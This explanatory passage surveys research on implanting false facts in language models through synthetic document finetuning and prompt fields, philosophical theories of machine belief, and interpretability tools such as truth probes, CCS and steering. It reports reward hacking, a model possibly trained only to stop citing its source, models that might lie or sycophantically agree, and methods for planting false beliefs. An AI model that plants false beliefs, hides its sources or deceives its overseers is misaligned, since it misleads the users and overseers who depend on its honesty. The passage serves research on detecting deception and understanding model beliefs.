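For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activity to tell ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. After both prompting and synthetic documents, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. But the prompted models abandoned many of the same claims when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence that a model will stand by a claim.

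They therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and used a probe to look for any pattern that separated the 20 false facts from the other 40. They trained the probe on 59 of the facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

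The probe may detect a false fact even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. Training on true facts through the same kind of documents was meant to prevent such shortcuts but may not have removed them all.

### A fact in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger avoided this by training a model to rely on a marked field in its prompt. During training, each document followed a field containing the fact it was about. They then compared this model, on facts new to it, with 25 models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

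On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the model that read the fact in its prompt used it nearly as often as the models trained on that fact. The exception was events after the training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. Under pushback, it kept asserting the fact less often than the finetuned models, but more often than an ordinary model with the fact in its prompt. In this test, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model had to assert the fact at the start and still assert it after both objections. This is what one would expect if it were weighing one sentence in its context against another, without having been trained on thousands of documents stating the fact.

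Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source made it hold to the fact more firmly under pushback, though still less firmly than the separately trained models. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training may have taught it only to stop mentioning the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed new facts much more often than it adopted them. After training on 1,000 to 4,000 facts, it went along with new ones about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of replies.

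The comparison also showed an unwanted side effect of finetuning on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River. The models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real from fictional, while the model trained to read facts from its prompt kept most of this ability. This decline isn't a revision of connected beliefs, because a false claim about, say, the film stock used for *The Godfather* has no bearing on whether a river exists.

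### One belief or many associations?

A model trained on 40,000 consistent documents may have formed a connected belief, or it may have learned many separate associations that produce the same answers. If one document links cakes to 450°F, another links bakery safety to very hot ovens, and a third links hot ovens to repair bills, the model can answer questions about all three without working out any consequences itself. The language model that wrote the documents would have worked them out already, and the trained model would have learned the written conclusions, as did the model that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

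One of the transcripts fits this explanation. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that financial traders are unconsciously drawn to prices in certain mathematical ratios, then asked the model whether a finance degree should include psychology courses. The model said it should, and cited a researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a 23% gain at a hedge fund, all invented in the description of the false world. The recommendation follows from the implanted claim, but the model may have reached it by recalling those details rather than by reasoning from the claim.

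Slocum and colleagues also changed how varied the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. When every document paraphrased the same description, the model answered direct questions about the fact as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the fact elsewhere. They conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the fact with what it already knows. The result is equally consistent with the model learning separate associations, because varied documents also supply more of them.

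Other findings are harder to explain by association alone. The models trained only on English documents but gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so what they learned was not tied to English wording. The documents are also unlikely to have covered everything the researchers asked about, such as the odds of finding distant planets. A more decisive experiment would keep one consequence of the changed fact out of every document and then test whether the model infers it.

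The models also did not acquire the facts the way a careful person forms a belief. When the researchers added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, belief in the egregious facts fell, but belief in the others hardly changed. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, or to nobody in particular, made no difference. Belief was blocked altogether only when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the facts were true. The model then answered normally once the instructions were removed.

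The more probability the original model gave to a false answer before training, the more fully it took up the fact. This accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Existing knowledge therefore offered some resistance, as it would in a person. The resistance could come from a network of connected beliefs that the new claim contradicts, or simply from the amount of text from which the model had learned the original answer.

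*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model has adopted an implanted belief raises the same problem as checking whether an ordinary model believes something. In either case, the model might be playing a role, or might believe the claim in one context but not in another.

An implanted claim may also fail to affect a model's behaviour as a belief would be expected to. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a training task to score well without doing the task, and models that learn it can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The documents said that such hacks help developers find and fix flaws. A model that believed this would have less reason to see its own hacking as bad conduct,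 and so less reason to extend bad conduct to other settings, but the finetuning did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

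## What would a language model need in order to have beliefs?

Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false law of gravity. The model used the law in calculations but rejected it when asked to critique a text. Whether the model believed the law depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think having a belief depends on what goes on inside the believer, while others think it depends only on what the believer does.

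### Three theories of belief

On a representational theory of belief, such as Jerry Fodor's or Fred Dretske's, a woman who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital. This state also has the right effects on what she says, concludes and does. To find out whether a language model believes the same thing, we would have to look for such a state inside it.

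On a dispositional theory, a person believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if she tends to behave as though it were. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version that also includes tendencies to think and feel, such as being surprised by a guidebook that calls Sydney the capital. He allows for in-between cases, in which a person has some of these tendencies but lacks others, and there is no simple answer to whether she holds the belief. A model that names Canberra as the capital but sends visitors to Sydney to watch Parliament could be such a case. A model without feelings would lack some of the tendencies Schwitzgebel includes, even if it always behaved as though Canberra were the capital.

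Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain its behaviour. An interpreter has to work out the beliefs and desires together. If a woman drives to Canberra, she may believe that Parliament sits there and want to watch it, or believe that it sits in Sydney and want to avoid it. Only more of her behaviour can show which explanation is right. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this approach to ChatGPT.

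The best argument for judging belief by behaviour alone is that people have always attributed beliefs to one another without seeing inside anyone's head. The strongest objection is an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block, which looks up each reply in a table that covers every possible conversation. It would talk exactly like someone with beliefs while using only recall, and most people find it hard to accept that it believes anything. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that nobody could build so large a table, so any real machine that talks this well must work in some other way. Language models are far too small to contain such a table, which is a good reason to ask how they do work.

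In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think it will be easier to settle whether language models have beliefs on a representational theory, because researchers can examine everything inside a model but have much less evidence of its behaviour than of people's.

### "It only predicts the next token"

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model, with no search tools or cameras attached, doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally all it does is predict sequences of words. The underlying idea is that a believer must be able to check beliefs against the world. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge can open the door and find that she was wrong, but a bare model has access only to text.

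In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply, much as Millière and Buckner do, that this confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because it helped. Similarly, a model trained to predict text about Australia may do better if it keeps track of which city is the capital. This shows only that a model could track the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any does.

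In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat the objection as a debunking argument, which tries to explain away the evidence for a claim. When a model states that Canberra is Australia's capital, the critic says that successful next-token prediction fully explains the statement, so we need not suppose that the model believes it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the argument works only if the two explanations compete and the critic's is better.

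These explanations may not compete. A neuroscientist could explain the woman's answer by describing her nerve cells, and few people would conclude that she has no belief about Canberra. "Predicting the next token" also covers many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" means answering an arithmetic problem, and the description applies whether the model adds the numbers or remembers the answer.

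The critic's prediction account is simpler because it involves no beliefs, but simplicity is decisive only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that they aren't, because the prediction account fits any reply. It would explain "Sydney" as easily as "Canberra", so we can't use it to work out which to expect. If we say the model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, we can predict what it will say about embassies, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

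We can predict some specific behaviour of a language model from how it was trained. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the way GPT-4 was trained that it would decode ciphers better when the answer was a common sentence, and they were right. But facts about training don't rule out beliefs, because a system can have beliefs and also favour likely words.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that debunking may succeed in other cases. For example, a model's training text contains many descriptions of pain and joy, which may fully explain why it can write as though it felt them.

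One worry is that a model trained only on text lacks the contact with the world that beliefs require. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever seeing an island. They argue that when one islander describes a new catapult, the octopus won't know what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus could represent, but they point out that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that cats cause people to write about cats, so even a model trained only on text has an indirect causal connection to cats.

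Many current models also process images and search the web, so the objection no longer applies to them in its simplest form. But a model can have access to evidence without responding to it well. In the tests of implanted facts, models followed false search results about as readily as true ones.

The philosopher Grace Helton holds that someone believes something only if they are able to change their mind about it when they meet strong evidence against it. A deployed model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the information stored in them seems to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's internal activity does change as it reads, so it could have beliefs for the length of a conversation. On this view, the model would have no belief about Australia's capital until a prompt brought the fact out. People, by contrast, have standing beliefs, which they keep even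 when they aren't thinking about them.

### Being true and being useful

Even if a model represents the world, its representations might not be beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares believing with imagining. If someone falsely imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, being false doesn't make her imagining defective, but it would be enough to make a belief defective, even if the belief made her a more confident cook.

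Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a model that has only been through pretraining are correct if they help predict the training text, whether or not they are true. Suppose a developer trained a model entirely on letters by people who thought Sydney was Australia's capital. A state that represented Sydney as the capital would be false, but it would meet this standard because it would help the model predict the letters. More accurate representations would often improve a model's predictions, but accuracy would matter only for that reason.

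This argument is harder to answer than Shanahan's because it grants that models may track the truth. But the same reasoning might also imply that the states of a toad's visual system have no job except survival, since evolution selected that system for helping toads survive. Many philosophers think these states instead represent small, dark, moving objects, because they helped toads catch flies by tracking such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein think training selects a model's states in a similar way. If so, a state that improved the model's predictions by tracking Australia's capital has the job of tracking it, and fails at that job if the state is false.

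The disagreement is about whether the means can set the standard or only the end can. Hofweber and colleagues don't settle it, but they think most of the models people use could have beliefs anyway. Developers finetune these models with human ratings that reward truthful replies, so truth becomes part of what the models' states are for. They think a camera could have the same effect, and so could training text selected because it was true, but not text that merely happened to be true.

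They acknowledge that raters reward answers the raters believe are true, which may be false. Raters also seem to prefer answers that agree with them, which makes the problem more serious because a model could learn to say whatever its user already thinks.

Being selected for truth can't be enough for belief either. The editors of an encyclopedia choose its entries for their truth, and an entry is defective if it is false, but the encyclopedia doesn't believe anything because it never uses its entries. An internal state can be a belief only if the system uses it.

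### Four requirements for an internal state

With people, we can often learn how strongly they believe something by paying them for accurate forecasts. In one scheme, someone who announces a credence of x in a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is p, she can expect to receive

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

which is largest when x = p. With a real credence of 0.7, she can expect 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and 75 cents if she announces 0.9, so honesty pays.

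Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not want it. A developer could use the payments as a reward in training, but that would change the model's answers as well as measure them. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. They set out four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

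The first requirement is accuracy, which means that the claims an internal state marks as true should mostly be true, at least on questions the model should be able to answer. This excludes states that don't help explain why the model succeeds. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so they can't use questions about free will or next year's economy. Davidson thought that, similarly, to understand a person whose language we don't know, we have to start by assuming that most of what she believes about obvious things is true.

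Accuracy alone isn't enough to make a state a belief, because other properties correlate with truth on settled questions. The state might instead track which claims most Westerners accept, or which are easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that a method based on accuracy alone failed when they added sentences containing "not".

The state should also be coherent. If it marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should mark the negation as false and any paraphrase as true. How it marks a combined claim, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Proust was a French author", should also be consistent with how it marks each part. This requirement excludes states that track a sentence's wording instead of its meaning. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because the claims in a carefully plotted novel are consistent with one another, and a state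 that marked those claims as true would meet the requirement.

Uniformity means that the state works the same way for every subject, so a marker that researchers could read for cities but not for numbers would not meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the requirement as practical, because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. They accept that a model could track the truth with different states for different subjects, and that it would then have beliefs in some sense. The banana experiment suggests that this is possible, so a lack of uniformity seems too weak a reason to deny that a model has beliefs.

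The remaining requirement is that the model uses the state. Information that researchers can read from the network doesn't count if it has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking whether the answers get worse in the expected way. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing that sentence as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that state.

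It is hard to test more generally whether a system uses its beliefs, because its behavior also depends on its goals. A system that aims to deceive people benefits from accurate beliefs just as an honest one does, but it will write different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs as a starting point for identifying false ones. Once researchers have found the state that marks ordinary truths, they can check whether it also marks a falsehood, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. This responds to a possible objection that the accuracy requirement denies beliefs to anyone who is systematically wrong.

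### How strongly a model believes something

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from the probabilities of tokens to credences in propositions. They ask the model whether a proposition p is the case and look at the probabilities of its possible replies. If a is the total probability of every reply that agrees, and d is the total probability of every reply that disagrees, then

credence in p = a / (a + d)

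Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, other ways of agreeing 0.15, ways of disagreeing 0.20, and replies that avoid the question 0.20 (invented figures). Its credence is the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of either agreeing or disagreeing, which is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Adding up the different ways of agreeing accounts for the many wordings of one answer. The division excludes replies that avoid the question, such as saying that it can't discuss such matters.

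Hofweber and colleagues leave replies such as "I am certain that it is" out of their calculation of a model's credence, because otherwise they couldn't ask whether a model that writes "I am certain" has a high credence.

The definition applies to any proposition, but it has weaknesses. A model that tends to say yes, as ChatGPT did with research hypotheses, could have a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is Australia's capital and, when asked the opposite question, 0.60 that it isn't. It is hard to tell whether such a model has incoherent beliefs or just a habit of saying yes. The credence also comes from a yes-or-no question, and a model may use a different mechanism when it names the capital itself. Hofweber and colleagues say their method measures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

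### Acting on a representation

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that models represent the world is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could still read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the model's choice of moves changed to match. It also played just as well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training. Other researchers have found that the model chooses moves partly by using many narrow rules, so it may represent the board without reasoning about it in a very general way.

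Belief also requires a tendency to act. Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider it a serious obstacle that a chatbot only writes text. We wouldn't doubt that a person who did everything by typing had beliefs. Some models now control robot arms, and others write software over many steps, breaking a goal into parts, running tests and changing the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such a program believes the error is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

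Some reasons for caution are that the user sets the program's goal, that its apparent values come from several layers of training and instructions that may conflict, and that each session starts without memory of the last one. The lack of memory matters less for facts stored in the weights than for what the program learned about a user's files.

They regard instability as the most serious threat. If a small change in a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, a fixed set of beliefs and goals can't easily explain its behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday needn't agree with one that wrote poetry on Monday. Or the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

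Both replies have problems. If every conversation has its own agent, we can't say that GPT-5 believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, only that a particular conversation's agent does. This reply also doesn't explain contradictions within one conversation. If we explain contradictions as lies, we need evidence of what the model believes besides what it says, or we could explain away any answer. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether models have the right tendencies to act is still an open question.

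### How inconsistent can a believer be?

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a common argument against machine minds, which they call the robustness strategy. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording but incorrectly in another, it seems to lack the understanding that the correct answer suggested. Similarly, if a student did well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor would reasonably suspect that she had memorised the answers.

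One reply is that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. The question is so similar to a familiar one that they give the familiar answer. Nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about Noah. Some early or small language models made the same mistake.

The wording of a question can also reverse people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Of those told that 400 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% preferred it.

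These comparisons are limited because the disease experiment concerns a difficult choice, whereas many of the models' failures involve simple facts. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia won't usually name Sydney because someone rephrased the question.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave a more general argument against expecting too much of believers. Checking a set of beliefs for contradictions by brute force means going through every combination of true and false. With 138 independent beliefs, there are 2¹³⁸ combinations, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than 60 billion years. No finite believer can be perfectly consistent, so Cherniak required only minimal rationality. A believer must draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs and must sometimes remove contradictions.

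David Lewis wrote that he once believed Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He used these beliefs on different occasions, but never all three together. When he noticed the contradiction, he concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west. Philosophers call beliefs divided in this way fragmented. Andy Egan has argued that fragmentation can be useful, because a false belief does less damage if it affects only part of a person's thinking.

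The model with two laws of gravity looks fragmented in this sense, using one law to solve problems and another to judge texts. But Lewis corrected himself once he considered his conflicting beliefs together, and a model should do the same if we are to excuse its contradictions for the same reason. Models often do become more consistent when the related questions or answers are in the prompt, but the correction lasts only as long as that text stays there. Lewis's correction was presumably permanent.

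Fragmentation also can't excuse every inconsistency. If we allow a separate fragment for every prompt, we can describe any set of answers, even a random one, as fragmented belief. Attributing beliefs would then not help us predict what the model will say next. Fragmentation is a useful idea only if a few fragments account for many answers.

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models ought to be consistent at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because the standards of rationality don't apply to it. On their account, people ought to be consistent because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. Pretraining teaches a model to match a body of text that is full of contradictions, so consistency would make the model worse at its task. Once developers train a model to be truthful, it ought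 to be consistent, since two contradictory claims can't both be true.

If this is right, a contradiction in a truthful model's answers is a fault in its beliefs and doesn't show that it has none. Davidson thought, however, that we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs at all unless most of them fit together. The two positions are compatible, since someone could be consistent enough to have beliefs but less consistent than they should be.

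The more features of human belief we include in the definition, the more a model must have in common with people to have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues note that people usually feel uncomfortable when they encounter evidence against their beliefs. If belief requires that discomfort, a model without feelings can't believe anything. If it requires only choosing between actions according to the circumstances, a chess computer may have beliefs.

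Grzankowski and colleagues propose that a model has beliefs in a minimal sense if it has internal states that represent claims and have the causal role that Fodor described. Even if this falls short of a full account of human belief, they think it describes a real kind of mental state. They also count people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as some evidence that the word "belief" applies. That evidence seems weak because, as they acknowledge, people have also attributed minds to very simple chatbots.

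### Asking what a book thinks

Anthropic researcher Josh Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. He doubts that there is a single opinion behind the model's answers. The Decoder also quotes a different comparison of his, in which Claude wanders off during a conversation and the user is left talking to something else. The two comparisons have different implications, because a book has no opinions, while the second comparison involves two speakers who might each have their own.

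The comparison with a book works fairly well for a model that has only been through pretraining, since such a model has learned to continue the writing of people who disagree. It works less well in other respects. The text on one page of a book doesn't affect the text on another, but what a model writes early in a conversation affects what it writes later. A model can also combine a stored fact with one in the prompt to draw a conclusion. If someone points out that it has praised both pizza and pasta, it can withdraw one of the answers or explain that it likes both.

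Batson is right that a model's answers to two questions may come from different parts of the model, so there may be no answer to what it really thinks on a particular point. But this can be true of people too. Before David Lewis noticed his mistake about Princeton, he would have said that the street and the railway were parallel, and he would also have given directions that put them at right angles.

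## Can beliefs be found inside the network?

Researchers usually look for the kind of internal state that Herrmann and Levinstein describe by training a truth probe, which uses a model's internal activity to score each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

### Building a truth probe

Researchers start with statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". They run each one through the model and record the vector at the last token in one chosen layer. Only that position has information from the whole sentence, because the model reads from left to right. A linear probe then computes

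score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the recorded vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the scores match the labels "true" and "false". The probe receives only the vectors, so if it can classify new sentences as true or false, the vectors must contain information that correlates with truth. The weights w define a direction, and the score depends on how far h extends along it. If the probe works, researchers call this a truth direction.

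In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks, rather than linear formulas, as probes on 6,084 statements about six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so a probe that had learned only about animals would fail on cities.

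Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Their probes classified 69–97% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer. The highest figure was for capital cities, a topic they had added, which overlaps with the cities in the training set. They also kept the best of ten probes each time, so a typical probe would do somewhat worse.

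A flexible probe might learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the model. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) ran this check on DeepSeek-R1 as it worked on multiple-choice questions. The flexible probe reached 88% accuracy with real labels and 28% with random ones, so most of its success came from information in the model. A linear probe reached only 32%, which shows that linear probes can fail even when the information is there.

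### A probe without labels

Probes of this kind can only be trained if someone knows the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to work even when nobody does. It relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out with each answer, giving two statements x⁺ and x⁻. It records the model's vector for each, then subtracts the average vector of all the "yes" statements from one and of all the "no" statements from the other. This is meant to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no" themselves. A linear probe turns the two vectors into scores p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

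(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. Two scores of 0.5 would also satisfy it, so the second term penalises the probe when neither score is close to 0. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the data. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one reply. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

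They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% with the misleading questions and 82.1% without them. The model's activity therefore still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when its replies had become less reliable.

The formula gives the same result if every score is reversed, so it can't be used to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%. The scores also aren't credences. A probe that reported a model's credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation would have a penalty of 0.16, but scores of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the penalty to 0.0001.

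### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested both methods on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe had been right on 81–83% of ordinary science statements it had not trained on. It was right on only 37–41% of negated science statements, worse than guessing, and on 43–56% of negated statements about companies.

A probe that ignored "not" would score each negated statement the same as the original, and would be right about 18% of the time on negated science statements. The probes were somewhere between ignoring the word and handling it correctly. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated science statements only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlated with truth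 in the training sentences.

CCS did no better. Its probes, trained on simple statements and their negations, satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. In the model's last layer, statements without "not" scored 0.97 on average and statements with it scored 0.04, although only about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect the negation. Exactly one statement in each pair contains "not", so marking that one false and the other true always makes their scores add up to 1.

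Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but didn't. A better way of hiding the wording might work, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even if the wording is removed, the next most prominent difference between the statements may not reflect the model's knowledge.

Levinstein and Herrmann also gave a more general reason for doubt, which is that formulas of this kind can't single out truth. For any property P, such as being commonly believed, probability theory guarantees that

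Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

This is true because the second claim is the denial of the first. But it is a slightly loose argument about CCS, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" would have to apply the same test to the negated sentence, and the two scores could then add up to less than 1.

Their simpler example doesn't have this problem. Suppose most people think Sydney is Australia's capital, and a probe has learned to detect what most people think. It will score "Sydney is the capital of Australia" near 1 and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" near 0. The scores add up to 1 and the penalty is almost zero, but both scores are wrong.

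### More than one direction for truth

According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated statements because it was trained only on affirmative ones. The paper found two directions connected with truth. A general one distinguishes true statements from false ones however they are worded, and a second one reverses when a statement is negated.

In a simplified version of this effect, the general direction has a value of +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second direction has the same values for ordinary statements and the opposite values for negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't distinguish the two directions, so it might give the general one a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 0.6. A true ordinary statement then scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, but a true negated statement scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the probe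 marks it false.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements should push the probe towards the general direction. Levinstein and Herrmann included 550 negated statements about companies, but these made up only about 3% of their training data, which may be why they helped so little.

The evidence for a general direction has since grown. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite Marks and Tegmark, who argue that in sufficiently large models true and false statements separate along a line, and that altering the activity there changes whether the model treats a statement as true. Friedman and Duede also cite Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) among the work suggesting that many of the early problems can be overcome. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an early to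 middle layer, to separate truths from lies with 94% accuracy. In later layers, the information was lost or could no longer be separated so simply.

A probe that generalises to negated statements may still fail on other variations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of statements they had handled in their original form, and concludes that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. This brittleness counts against calling the representations beliefs, just as answers that change with the wording count against saying that a model holds a belief.

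### From reading a state to changing it

Even an accurate probe might pick up information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts would be accurate, but they wouldn't be the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions.

Researchers therefore also try steering, which means changing the model's activity while it runs. They add a multiple of the truth direction to the vector in some layer,

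h′ = h + αw

and check whether the answers change. A positive α should make the model treat a statement as more likely to be true, and a negative one as less likely. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied this to retractions, in which a model withdraws a wrong answer it has just given. Models rarely did so. Whether they did depended on whether a probe showed that the model took the answer to be true, and steering along that direction changed how often they retracted. This is better evidence than a changed reply to "true or false?", since admitting a mistake is something a person does because of what they believe.

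In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements together. They applied linear probes, with controls, to the main vector that passes from layer to layer and to the outputs of individual attention heads.

| Requirement | What they found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did |
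| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects |

The results were most encouraging for the attention heads. This fits *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), in which probes on the heads' outputs consistently did better than probes on a whole layer. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the job it does.

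The finding on uniformity is an advance, because in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought there was weak evidence against it. However, varied training data makes it easier to find a direction that works across subjects. The finding shows that such a direction exists, but not that the model relies on it for every subject. Coherence was the weakest result, and models' answers are often incoherent too.

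Steering shows that a direction can affect a model's answers, but it may work even if the model doesn't normally use that direction much. Steering along a direction that made the model more inclined to say "yes" would also change its true-or-false answers without changing what it took to be true. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues more broadly that probes and steering vectors target statistics of a model's answers instead of concepts. If so, a truth probe may be predicting what the model will say, and we would expect steering to work whether or not the model has judged anything to be true.

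### Following an answer as it forms

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested a proposed indicator of consciousness, though they don't claim that models are conscious. They counted as a belief any internal representation of a possible answer that forms in response to a prompt, and they used no truth labels.

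Researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that contained a false claim, such as the wrong manufacturer for a car. While the model reasoned towards its answer, they copied its internal vectors into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, the vector counted as containing "Nissan". An answer's dominance is the share of positions and layers whose vectors contain it. The true answer's dominance minus the false answer's gives a score between −1 and 1.

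The table shows the median difference for questions about facts. A positive number means that the true answer dominated.

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
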